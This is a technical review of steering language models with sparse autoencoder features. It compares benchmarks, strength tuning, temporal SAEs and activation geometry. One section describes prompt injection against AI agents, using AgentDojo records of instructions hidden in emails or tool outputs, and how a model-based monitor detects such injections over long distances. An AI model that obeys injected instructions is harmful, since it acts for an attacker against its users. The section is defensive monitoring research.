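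Filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the average, because each concept in this dataset is paired with one feature. The filtered score therefore covers only the remaining concepts, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all of them. The filter can identify a feature that won't work for someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept, but it doesn't supply a better one.

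### Relabelling features with tagged posts

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen took the opposite approach, starting with features and looking for matching names among the tags on Stack Exchange posts. They excluded features with an output score below 0.001 and rare tags, then kept the 50 best feature-tag matches from each of 11 forums. They steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 on 20 instructions per feature. For each feature, they tried 20 strengths, chose one, and scored it on instructions not used to choose it.

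For several forums, the average score was close to the LoRA scores in *AXBENCH*, which are around 0.6 for this model. Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose with the new labels, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to write about than a typical Neuronpedia label.

The features scored nearly as well as prompting on the concept mark alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction-following. With an "alcohol" feature held on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning to drink responsibly, and the reply scored 1.5. With a "China" feature, the model answered a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply got full marks for the concept but zero for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "*controlled* damage" and consider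 it more useful for research than for production.

The judge also makes mistakes. When a "Spain" feature made the model write code comments in Spanish, the judge gave the output zero for the concept. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates tended to score some criteria more generously than the judge, but the trial showed no clear bias.

The method did not transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, where Jørgensen and Hansen could not get good steering from a public set of SAEs.

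### How much comes from selection, and how much from tuning?

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels, the choice of features and the search for a strength together. They write that the original *AXBENCH* experiment used one strength for all features, and that tuning each feature separately suits SAEs better. But Wu and colleagues, who ran that experiment, state that they chose the strength separately for every concept. If so, both experiments tuned strengths separately and differed in which strengths they tried. The original scaled its 14 strengths to each feature, while Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same fixed values for every feature.

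An ablation gives better evidence that selecting features improves steering. Jørgensen and Hansen compared the features their pipeline selected with random ones, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both, so new labels cannot explain the difference in results. The selected features steered better, even when the pipeline left out the output score.

How the pipeline matches features to tags may help explain this result. A feature always had to be active on at least 5 per cent of a post's tokens, which excludes features that fire once or twice in a long post and favours those that stay active or recur. The selected features may therefore be among the more persistent ones in an ordinary SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test whether persistence was the cause, and their pipeline also favours common topics, which might be easier to steer towards anyway.

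Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference to their results. In the earlier experiment by Arad and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.001 also gave modest gains. The large jump came at 0.1, and only at layer 20, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

The evidence isn't enough to determine exactly how much of the improvement comes from selecting features and how much comes from tuning. Two groups that steered with unselected features on the same benchmark got scores that differ by a factor of 1.5 at one layer and 2.8 at another. That difference is as large as the gains from selection, so only comparisons within a single experiment are informative. Those comparisons suggest that selection helps, but none isolates the effect of tuning.

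### Variation from feature to feature

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly different features had to be steered to get the same effect. The researchers chose features that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and also shifted the model's output. They added each feature's decoder direction at strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points across 100 prompts.

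| Model | Layer | Features tested | Never reached the target | Median strength of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 100 | 12% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 100 | 27% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 75 | 3% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 100 | 46% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 300 | 0% | 5 |

At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, 23 of the 100 features needed a strength of 2, 39 needed 3, 25 needed 5 and one needed 10. A fixed strength of 3 would therefore have worked for at most 62 of them, even though all 100 had already been selected for their relevance. Khan and colleagues excluded about 24 per cent of the outputs at this layer because they were too short, repetitive or improbable. Their keyword test for refusals detected only 57.5 per cent of real ones, so the strengths in the table are probably too high.

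Features with close neighbours in the SAE tended to need less steering strength. Their decoder directions overlap, so steering with one feature also pushes the activations along its neighbours' directions, which adds to the effect when those neighbours also promote refusal. The rank correlation between this crowding and the strength required was −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 at layer 20 of the 9B model. Crowding can therefore be used to sort features roughly into easy and hard ones to steer with, but it explained almost none of the variation in the actual strength required.

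### Steering with several related features

If neighbouring features share a concept, steering with only one of them misses some of the concept's effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested this by steering with many features at once. Existing methods compare feature activations on contrasting examples, such as toxic and harmless replies, and steer with a combination of the k features whose activations differ most. As k increased from 100 to 1,500, steering success rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell.

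Liu and colleagues tested whether the ranking picked the best features by keeping the top 50 and replacing the next 50 with a random draw from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets outperformed the original top 100.

Feature splitting can leave some of a concept's features with a low rank. To address this, they work down the ranking and combine each high-ranked feature with the features whose directions are most similar to it, giving less weight to the less similar ones.

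Liu and colleagues tested the method with four ranking rules on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. The tasks were to make text more positive or negative, to make it less toxic, and to control whether the model answers from its training or from its prompt. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points, and half of the gains were below about 1.2 points. Fluency barely changed. On a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, results were slightly worse in one of 12 comparisons.

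The results table lists the largest gain, from 80.80 to 85.30 per cent on toxicity with Llama, under the rule that ranks features by their difference in mean activation, but the accompanying text attributes it to a different rule, SpARE.

The added neighbours are not always related in meaning. One neighbour of a feature for differing values in relationships was a feature for programming errors, with a similarity of 0.44. A feature for anger had a far more plausible neighbour, a feature for profanity, but their similarity was only 0.20. Some of the gain may therefore come from something other than recombining the pieces of a split concept, or the feature labels may be wrong.

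### Variation from prompt to prompt

An average over ten or twenty instructions can hide the fact that a feature works well on some and fails on others. Researchers had this problem with steering vectors before 2025. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) cites 2023 work in which such vectors failed to carry over to new prompts. Another example is a 2024 study by O'Brien and colleagues, in which SAE steering improved a safety behaviour but harmed unrelated abilities.

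Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The contexts were 48-token extracts from Wikipedia. In some the feature fired strongly, in some it fired weakly or not at all, and others were chosen at random. Duan added the feature's decoder direction once, at the last token, with a strength of 1, and recorded how the scores for all possible next tokens changed. Duan defined stability as the average cosine similarity between the change in each context and the mean change over all contexts.

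For example, suppose a feature shifts the scores in one direction in three-quarters of the contexts and by the same amount in the opposite direction in the rest. The mean change points in the majority's direction, so the similarity is 1 in three-quarters of the contexts and −1 in the others, giving a stability of 0.5. A second version of the measure ignores the sign, so this feature would score 1. Duan used the second version to decide which features steer cleanly, so a feature that reverses its effect in some contexts could still qualify as steering cleanly.

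Properties that can be computed easily before steering, such as a feature's firing pattern and its similarity to other features, predicted stability and side effects to some extent, but the most useful property differed from model to model. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be cleaner were more stable on new text and disturbed other features less. In Pythia-70M, only the gain in stability was clear. In Llama, the selected features had fewer side effects but were no more stable. In Gemma 2 2B, which much of the temporal work uses, screening partly reduced side effects but did not find features that behave more consistently across prompts.

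These results concern a single steered token and the scores for the next one. Over a long generation, small differences between prompts could grow.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) suggests why steering with some features may have inconsistent effects. Some features appear to help with operations such as copying a word from the prompt or linking a name to its attribute. The tokens these features promote depend on the prompt, so steering by the same fixed amount can have different effects on different prompts. Controlling these operations may require an intervention that adapts to the prompt.

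### Variation from one training run to the next

SAE training starts from random values, and two runs on the same data can end with substantially different features, as Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to reduce this variation by adding a penalty on large weights:

λ ( ‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖² )

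Their training also fixes every decoder direction at length 1, which makes the decoder term constant. The penalty therefore acts only on the encoder.

They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and compared the features from three runs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other run, with a similarity above 0.7. For the steering test, they sampled 300 features from each kind of SAE and had a language model describe them. They then steered three prompts with each feature that got a valid description, always at a strength of 5. Another model judged whether steering had changed how the text related to the described concept.

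| | Ordinary SAE | With weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Usable features after training | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Share of usable features found in all three runs | under 2% | about 35% |
| Sampled features with a valid description | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steered texts | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |

The penalty doubled the success rate, but only among features that had a valid description. If the 115 features without one count as failures, the rate is 72 in 900, or 8 per cent. The penalty also removed most of the features in the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might do as well, but they did not train one to check.

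Even the better rate is low, though this may be partly because every feature was steered at the same strength. Features' interpretability scores also predicted steering success poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.06 without the penalty and 0.14 with it.

Features that match between two runs may not steer the same way either. If two decoder directions of length 1 have a similarity of 0.7, the threshold for a match, adding the second instead of the first gives 0.7 of the intended push, plus a push of √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71 at right angles to it. Whether the steered text would differ noticeably depends on how the model responds to that sideways push. Jedryszek and Crook drew their steering samples separately from each SAE, so they did not compare the text that matched features produce.

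## Do temporal features steer generation better?

Steering with ordinary SAE features often fails. A temporal SAE could help by putting more of the concept into the text for the same loss of readability, or by working over a wider range of steering strengths. Bhalla and colleagues claim the T-SAE does both, based on an experiment with about 30 concepts in Gemma 2 2B.

### The T-SAE experiment

They compared three SAEs: the T-SAE, their own Matryoshka SAE, and the best-performing public Matryoshka SAE for this model on Neuronpedia. For each concept, they looked for a matching feature in all three. They report 30 concepts but list 29. They steered with every feature at nine strengths: 10, 100, 150, 500, 1,000, 1,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. Llama 3.3 70B then graded each text from 0 to 3 on both success (the presence of the concept) and coherence.

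The scheme comes, with slight changes, from *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2025), an earlier paper by Bhalla and other collaborators. It treats steering as a trade-off, because stronger steering brings the intended subject into the text but eventually makes the text incoherent. Averaging the grades over all the features at one strength gives one point on a plot of coherence against success, and the nine strengths together give a curve. One SAE "Pareto-dominates" another if its text is at least as coherent at every level of success, and more coherent at some.

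The T-SAE dominated both Matryoshka SAEs on this test. But the success axis of the published plot ends at about 1.75, so even the best average grade was below 2, the grade for text "mostly related to the concept".

The coherence axis runs from 3 down to about 2. If half the steered texts were highly repetitive and scored 1, and the other half scored 3, the average would be 2. So if the plot includes all nine strengths, no more than about half the texts at any strength can have scored 1, even for the Matryoshka SAEs.

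### The same feature at three strengths

Bhalla and colleagues print examples of the model continuing the words "We find" at steering strengths of 6, 66 and 666, none of which is among the nine they graded.

| Concept | Strength | T-SAE | Their Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical case reports | 6 | A 40-year-old man with kidney failure and diabetes | A magnetic field acting on an electron gas |
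| Medical case reports | 66 | Two cases of kidney cysts | Children with repeated urinary infections |
| Medical case reports | 666 | A 42-year-old smoker with abnormal chest X-rays | The digits "25" over and over |
| Book titles and authors | 6 | A leadership book written with John C. Maxwell | A method for counting the roots of an equation |
| Book titles and authors | 66 | Essays on the history of Jews in Russia | Two Italian words about death, then a run of page numbers |
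| Book titles and authors | 666 | Reviews of the first two books in a series | A fragment of code, then single letters |

The Matryoshka SAE's medical feature has no visible effect at a steering strength of 6, works at 66 and fails at 666. Its book feature doesn't work at any of these strengths. Steering with the T-SAE's features keeps the text on the subject at all three strengths, which is what Bhalla and colleagues mean when they call it more "forgiving".

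The T-SAE's texts get worse at 666, but both are still far more readable than strings of digits or letters. In the medical report, a list introduced as three findings contains four, and the two books in the series are called *The Book of the Last Things* and *The Book of the Last Things as Things*.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feature. In their account, a token-level feature overwrites the model's choice of next token, so strong steering causes repetition, whereas a high-level feature changes how the model represents the text's meaning. The book examples only partly fit this account. The T-SAE's text begins "We find co-authored with" at strength 6 and "We find edited by" at strength 66. Both openings switch immediately to the vocabulary of book descriptions and break the grammar of the sentence being continued, which looks like a direct effect on the next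 token. The text then recovers and stays about books.

The choice of prompt also makes some of the medical results hard to interpret. "We find" is a common way to begin a scientific abstract, and a medical case report is a plausible continuation even without steering. No unsteered continuation appears beside the examples, and the judge grades each steered text without one. Some of the score for a concept such as "study related terms", which is also on the list, could therefore come from the prompt rather than from steering.

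### Are the features comparable?

The researchers' own Matryoshka SAE is the closest control for the contrastive loss because it has the same number of features, sparsity and 20:80 split, and they trained it on the same layer and dataset. The public SAE differs in more ways. Its feature numbers go above 32,000, so its dictionary is about twice as large, which makes feature splitting more likely.

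The matching of concepts is rough, as a few rows from the list show. The public SAE's labels appear here in shortened form.

| T-SAE | Their Matryoshka SAE | Public Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| vaccines | vaccines | viruses and their genetic material |
| sports and leisure activities | sports players | sports and athletic activities |
| smells and scents | sensory input and perception | physical sensations of the body |
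| cold temperatures | temperature conditions | heating and temperature changes in materials |
| breastfeeding and milk | breastfeeding and diapers | milk and mastitis in dairy production |
| words related to Colorado or colon | Colorado | the state of Ohio |

The judge grades text against these labels, so narrow labels may lower the public SAE's score, as Bhalla and colleagues concede. For example, a text about a mother feeding her baby fits the T-SAE's label and much of the Matryoshka SAE's, but not the public SAE's label, which is about dairy cows.

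Neither of the paper's own two SAEs has consistently broader labels than the other. "Sports players" is narrower than "sports and leisure activities", but "sensory input and perception" is broader than "smells and scents". Mismatched labels are therefore a weaker objection to this comparison, though with 29 concepts, a few uneven pairs could still change the average.

The T-SAE's list also includes a feature that is not a topic, "Colorado or colon". The two words have little in common except their first letters, so the feature probably responds to spelling.

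### High-level and low-level features on the list

A more awkward problem is that some of the features used for steering, which Bhalla and colleagues describe as high-level, may be low-level. Their definition of the T-SAE puts the high-level features first, so that group would end at about number 3,277. Seven of the 29 T-SAE features on the list have higher numbers, including those for vaccines (10,213), the concept of life (12,301) and hope (6,988). If the trained T-SAE follows the numbering in the paper, those seven are low-level features, to which the contrastive loss never applied.

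This ordering seems to hold. Of the 29 features on the list, 22 are in the first 20 per cent of the dictionary, whereas a random draw from the whole dictionary would put about six there. Someone picking mostly high-level features would produce a list like this one.

Counting the partners in the same way shows an imbalance between the two SAEs.

| | Matryoshka partner in first 20% | Matryoshka partner in remaining 80% |
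|---|---|---|
| T-SAE feature in first 20% | 14 | 8 |
| T-SAE feature in remaining 80% | 1 | 6 |

Eight pairs compare a T-SAE feature from the first group with a Matryoshka feature from the second, and only one pair does the reverse. Nested training pushes the first group towards general features even without a contrastive loss, so some of the T-SAE's lead could come from comparing general features with specific ones. The book example is one of the eight pairs. In the medical example, both features are in the first group, and the Matryoshka feature still broke down at 666.

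The existing data could settle much of this. The 14 pairs in which both features come from the first group would test the contrastive loss more cleanly. Comparing the 22 T-SAE features that were probably trained with the contrastive loss with the seven that probably were not would also help, although the two sets cover different concepts.

Matching features by label does not control for how strongly they affect the output. Arad and colleagues' output score would be another easy way to check whether the T-SAE's features happened to be ones with a strong effect.

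### One strength for all features

The curves average over every feature at a single strength, which favours an SAE whose features all work at the same strength. Suppose one feature works only at strengths between 50 and 120, and another only between 120 and 600. At 100 only the first works, and at 500 only the second, so the average never shows both working, even though someone who tuned each feature separately would get good text from both.

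The spacing of the nine strengths makes this worse, because none falls between 10 and 100. A feature that worked only from 20 to 90 would fail at every strength tested. The Matryoshka SAE's medical feature, which worked at 66, may have had such a narrow range.

Most of the strengths are also very high. In Bhalla and colleagues' plot of four spliced texts, the activations of the strongest T-SAE features stay below about 50. Only the lowest of the nine strengths, 10, falls in that range, and the highest is about 300 times the top of the range. If the researchers set the activation to 10 instead of adding 10, steering at the lowest strength would weaken a feature at any token where its activation was already above 10.

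The T-SAE's advantage therefore reflects both how good the text is at each feature's best strength and how wide the range of workable strengths is, and the plot doesn't separate the two. The printed examples suggest that the range matters more. A wide range helps anyone who can't tune the strength for every feature, and the features that Khan and colleagues tested needed quite different strengths. But if each feature were tuned separately, as in *AXBENCH*, the gap between the T-SAE and the Matryoshka SAE might shrink.

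### Uncertainty and missing baselines

Bhalla and colleagues report no error bars for the steering results, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the noise. If grades vary between features with a standard deviation of 1 point, an average over 30 features has a standard error of 1/√30 ≈ 0.18. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.26, or less if the same concepts are hard for both SAEs. A gap of a quarter of a point at one strength could easily be noise. Gaps in the same direction at all nine strengths would be more convincing, although the nine points are not independent because they share the same features.

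The comparison also leaves out every method that does not use an SAE. Bhalla and colleagues cite the *AXBENCH* result as a reason to improve SAE steering, but they do not test the T-SAE against prompting or difference-in-means, which both beat SAE features there. Prompting would be a slightly unfair test for a base model, which is not trained to follow instructions. Difference-in-means needs only example texts with and without the concept, which are easy to find for vaccines or patents. The experiment supports the claim that the T-SAE steers better than two other SAEs, but it can't show that the T-SAE steers as well as simpler methods.

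### A panel of 1,000 features

*Beyond Token Scale*, by another group, retrained a T-SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and compared it with BatchTopK and the chunk-level SAEs. The researchers steered with 1,000 features from each SAE. For each feature, they added its decoder direction, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength γ, at every token of a 192-token prompt and at every generated token. The model generated at most 32 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token.

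A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared each steered continuation with the unsteered one from the same prompt. It gave a concept score C, where 50 means no change and 100 means that the concept dominates, and a coherence score H, where 100 means no added damage. The two combine as

s = C × (0.7 + 0.3 × H/100)

Mean-Chunk, the SAE that reconstructs chunk averages, had the highest average score. Its lead over the T-SAE and BatchTopK is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because of the scoring formula.

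| Steered continuation | C | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the unsteered one | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Clear move towards the concept, severe damage | 75 | 25 | 58 |
| Concept dominates, text unusable | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Clear move towards the concept, no damage | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| Concept dominates, text clearly damaged | 100 | 50 | 85 |

Damaged text that is full of the concept scores higher than clean text that moves clearly towards it. Even unusable text scores well above the neutral 50, whereas it would score zero in *AXBENCH*. The panel therefore measures how strongly features push the text more than how usable the result is.

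Each feature's score is also its best across the strengths tried. The standard strengths were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. If none of them changed any tokens, the researchers tried 15, 20, 30 and 50, stopping at the first that did. Taking the maximum can inflate scores by chance. For example, if a feature has no real effect on its concept and the judge's scores for it scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the best of five independent scores will average about 56. *AXBENCH* guards against this by splitting its instructions.

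Taking the maximum across strengths inflates every method's score equally only if the scores are equally noisy. It also hides whether a feature works at one strength but steers the wrong way at the others, so the panel can't show whether temporal features are less sensitive to the choice of strength.

### Who benefits from the labels and the sampling

The labels in this panel probably favour the chunk-level SAEs. For every SAE, a language model described each feature from whole 128-token passages, and was told to name a shared topic, style or purpose rather than look for a trigger word. That suits features that respond to an entire chunk. An ordinary feature that fires on the word "design" might be labelled as being about engineering, and the judge would then score it low even if steering with it filled the text with "design".

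The mix of features also matters. Among randomly chosen features, stable concepts were about twice as common in Mean-Chunk as in BatchTopK, and the T-SAE's share of 16.8 per cent was no higher than BatchTopK's. If the steering panel had a similar mix, Mean-Chunk could lead because more of its features represent a concept to steer towards, even if those features steer no better than the other models' concept features.

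Bhalla and colleagues asked a different question. They picked features with recognisable concepts, as someone who wanted to steer a model would, whereas a panel of 1,000 features shows how an SAE's features perform overall. The T-SAE's temporal loss applies to only a fifth of its dictionary, so a sample from the whole dictionary would consist mostly of low-level features.

The retrained T-SAE is not an exact copy of the original either. *Beyond Token Scale* divides each cosine similarity in the contrastive loss by 0.1, which the original loss does not do. In the earlier three-pair example, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the division lowers the row loss from 0.64 to

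−ln( e⁹ / (e⁹ + e¹ + e¹) ) ≈ 0.0007

The loss is almost zero once the features separate the texts this well, so further training does little to make matching tokens more alike. This training could produce different high-level features from the ones Bhalla and colleagues steered with.

Cross-Chunk had the highest persistence lift in the panel, but Mean-Chunk, which was trained on the same text with the same chunk lengths, steered better. The more persistent features therefore did not steer better here, at least over 32 tokens. A longer continuation would give persistence more chance to matter.

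Averaging may help for a simpler reason. For a fixed text with |T| tokens, adding αd to every token's vector changes their average by exactly that amount:

(1/|T|) Σ (xₜ + αd) = x̄ + αd

Adding a constant vector along one of Mean-Chunk's decoder directions therefore moves the chunk's average along a direction that the SAE learned for such averages. The same is true of the turn-averaged SAEs that Der and colleagues trained, which makes their features natural candidates for steering a whole reply. Der and colleagues used interventions to validate the edges of their attribution graphs, which tests whether the estimated effects between features are right but not whether a steered reply stays readable.

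### Slow features and prompt injection

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses prompt injection to test whether slow features affect a model's judgement. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, a web page or a tool's output, hoping an AI agent will obey it. The agent may not act on the instruction until hundreds of tokens after reading it, so a monitor has to keep track of it in the meantime.

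The researchers took records from AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for testing such attacks, in which Llama 3.3 70B acted as an agent doing banking, travel and office work. Each record contains a user's request, a stretch of untrusted text with or without an injection, and the agent's later actions. The researchers kept only attacks that failed, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing a malicious action. They then fed the records to Gemma 2 2B, which served as the monitor.

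To measure how long the signal lasts, they trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text and applied it, without retraining, up to 350 tokens later. At that last token, ordinary SAE features and the fast features of the Persistent SAE detected injections best. At longer distances, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the states of the slow features kept a clearer signal.

The SAE's memory alone is unlikely to explain this. Even the slowest example feature printed for Gemma loses almost all its state within 64 tokens, and a feature would need a coefficient of about 0.998 to keep half its state for 350 tokens. Luo and his co-authors suggest that the context the language model retains may also make the same slow features fire again. The agent's own words may contribute too, since an agent that refuses a suspicious instruction might comment on it, which would give the monitor new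 evidence long after the injection.

### A push of 10 per cent

For the steering part of the study, they added a question at each distance asking the monitor whether an injection had occurred. They built a direction from the features the probe had picked out and added it to the residual stream at the last token of the question. They scaled the direction to 10 per cent of the length of the monitor's own vector at that token, which can turn the vector by no more than about 6 degrees. They then repeated the test with the direction reversed.

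The outcome is the margin s, the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". The effect is half the difference between the two pushes, averaged over the records:

effect = ½ × average of [ s(x + αv) − s(x − αv) ]

If the margin is 1.4 with the positive push and 0.6 with the negative one, the effect is 0.4. This multiplies the odds of "yes" over "no" by about 1.5 (e^0.4) relative to the midpoint. It would not change a monitor's answer if the margin started at −3.

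Slow features gave the largest and most consistently positive effects at every distance. Directions from the baseline SAEs had small or negative effects, where a negative effect means that steering towards "injection" made the monitor less likely to answer "yes". This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that features that detect a concept often do little to produce it. The probe selects features that detect injections, and the slow features it selected also moved the answer in the right direction.

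Every push had the same relative length, so the result can't come from pushing harder along the slow directions. It could still come from selection, because the slow group contains only about 164 features, and limiting the probe to such a small group might lead it to better directions. Building a direction from the features of an ordinary SAE that are empirically the most persistent would show whether the new training is needed.

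This experiment steers at a single position and measures the effect on a single yes-or-no answer. It generates no text, so it can't show whether slow features keep a passage on topic or leave it readable. It also doesn't keep a feature active across tokens, which is where temporal features should have an advantage. Luo and his co-authors add that Gemma only reads records of another model's work, so the effect on its answer doesn't show whether the same steering would change what an agent does.

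## Does steering with a persistent feature keep activations in distribution?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that the T-SAE steered better than two Matryoshka SAEs because steering with its high-level features is closer to how those features behave in ordinary text. Steering usually holds a feature on at every token. A feature for a single word is never active that way in ordinary text, but the contrastive loss trains high-level features to stay similar from one token to the next. Exciting such a feature over a whole sequence is therefore, they write, "in-distribution for temporally consistent features". They did not measure how far steering moved the model's activations from natural ones.

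### What "in distribution" could mean

Steering does not keep activations in distribution if that strictly means matching an activation that some prompt could produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches none of these. Vocabulary and prompt length are limited, so prompts can produce only finitely many vectors at a given layer, and it is enough to show that a steered vector almost surely differs from each one. The squared distance between a steered vector and a given natural one is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero with probability zero. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is positive.

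The proofs cover random steering vectors and difference-in-means vectors. A vector built to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

Even adding a millionth of a decoder direction would fail this test, so the test can't separate good steering from bad. The same paper's experiments are more informative about distance. In three small chat models, Mishra and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the one whose natural activation was closest to a given vector. The search recovered the prompt exactly when the vectors were unsteered. After steering, even the closest token's activation was far away, and that token was usually the one already in the prompt. The steered vector therefore still resembled the original rather than another token's vector, but with an offset that no token reproduced.

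A more useful question is how closely steered activations resemble natural ones, and in what respect. The claim could mean any of four things:

- **Pattern over time:** the feature naturally stays on for as many tokens in a row as it does under steering.
- **Size:** its activation naturally reaches the value that steering gives it.
- **Combination:** the other features active at the same token normally occur together with it.
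- **Later effects:** the later layers, and the tokens that follow, behave as they would on natural text about the subject.

Training for persistence directly supports only the claim about pattern, and only partially, because the T-SAE's high-level features are still far from steady and, in the retrained versions, showed no clear gain in empirical persistence.

### A feature held on for 40 tokens

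In a hypothetical 40-token passage, a token-level feature has an activation of 8 at four tokens, and a persistent feature has an activation of 8 at 36 tokens. Both are zero elsewhere. Clamping adds the difference between the target and the natural activation, so the average change is the target minus the feature's average activation. That average activation is 0.8 for the token-level feature and 7.2 for the persistent feature.

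| Feature | Average push when clamped to 8 | Average push when clamped to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level, on at 4 tokens | 7.2 | 79.2 |
| Persistent, on at 36 tokens | 0.8 | 72.8 |

At a target activation of 8, the token-level feature needs nine times as large a push as the persistent feature. At a target of 80, it needs only 9 per cent more. The difference in push is 6.4 in both cases, but it hardly matters once the target is far above the feature's natural activations.

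Adding 8 to a feature's activation at every token removes the persistent feature's advantage, because both features' activations then increase by the same amount. The persistent feature reaches 16, twice its natural level, at 36 tokens, while the token-level feature reaches 16 at only four.

The example also favors the persistent feature because the passage is already about vaccines. People usually steer towards vaccines when the text is about something else. Both features then start near zero, so clamping them to 8 adds about 8 at every token. The persistent feature's remaining advantage is that it does stay at 8 for 40 consecutive tokens in other natural texts, while the token-level feature never does.

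### The size of the push

Bhalla and colleagues graded steering strengths up to 15,000. Most of these are far above the natural activations they plotted, so they resemble the right-hand column of the table above more than the left. For comparison, *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) steered the same model, Gemma 2 2B, with SAE features that trigger particular tasks. It tried strengths between 30 and 300 and had to choose a separate one for each feature.

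How much a given steering strength disrupts an activation vector depends on the vector's length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average length of 772 at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Bhalla and colleagues steered the base version at layer 12, where vectors may well be shorter, so 772 gives only a rough scale. The next table uses this length and assumes that the decoder direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the original vector. Steering with strength α then multiplies the vector's length by √(1 + (α/772)²).

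| Strength | Length relative to the original | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1° |
| 100 | 1.01 | 7° |
| 666 | 1.32 | 41° |
| 1,500 | 2.19 | 63° |
| 5,000 | 6.55 | 81° |
| 15,000 | 19.5 | 87° |

The average norm of 772 includes the prompt and its formatting tokens, whose activation vectors can be unusually long. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average was 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 over generated text. If Gemma behaves similarly, the table understates how much steering disrupts activations during generation.

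Gemma's later layers rescale the vector before using it, so the mix of directions in it matters more than its overall size. Steering at a strength of 15,000 would shrink the original content to about a twentieth of its usual share. Yet average coherence in the T-SAE experiment never fell below about 2 out of 3, which is surprising. The plot may leave out the highest strengths, or the SAE may measure activations in different units than the model does.

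Steering strengths are also hard to compare between SAEs because decoder directions can differ in length. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that every decoder direction checked in Gemma Scope has a length of exactly 1, while those in a comparable SAE for Llama range from 0.87 to 2.14. The same strength can therefore push activations more than twice as far for one Llama feature as for another.

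Steering with ordinary features often requires a long steering vector to have any effect. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that the vector often had to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer. Adding a vector of equal length at a right angle to the activation rotates the activation by 45 degrees.

One common safeguard scales the steered vector back to its original length. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines this with a limit on how far the vector may extend along the steering direction. In its experiments, the effect of steering levelled off as strength grew, whereas perplexity and repetition worsened sharply past a certain point. Rescaling restores the vector's length but not its direction. At a steering strength of 1,500, the vector would still point 63 degrees away from the original, and every other feature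 in it would have less than half its former strength.

The size of the steering strength also creates a problem for the argument from persistence. In the printed examples, the T-SAE's advantage is most striking at a strength of 666. That is more than ten times the strongest natural activations that Bhalla and colleagues plotted, so a natural pattern over time should help least there. If the T-SAE's decoder directions are shorter, steering at 666 could change the model's activations less than the number suggests. But shorter directions would also weaken the T-SAE at a strength of 6, where its features had more visible effect than the Matryoshka SAE's. A difference in how the decoder directions affect later layers would fit both observations better.

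### Which other features are active

Clamping sets one feature's activation and leaves the others unchanged. In a natural passage about vaccines, features for disease, medicine and clinical trials are probably active too. If the vaccine feature is clamped while the model is writing about a magnetic field, the activation vector combines a strong signal for vaccines with the usual signals for physics. Clamping a persistent feature causes this mismatch just as clamping a token-level one does.

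Strong steering can also activate unintended features. Suppose another feature's encoder direction has a similarity of 0.05 with the steered decoder direction, and both have length 1. Pushes of 6, 66 and 666 then raise that feature's encoder value by 0.3, 3.3 and 33, and the last of these is within the range of the strongest natural activations. If directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions were random, about 130 of 16,384 features would have at least this much similarity, whereas the T-SAE normally uses about 20 features per token. Running the encoder again on the steered vector would show how many of these features activate.

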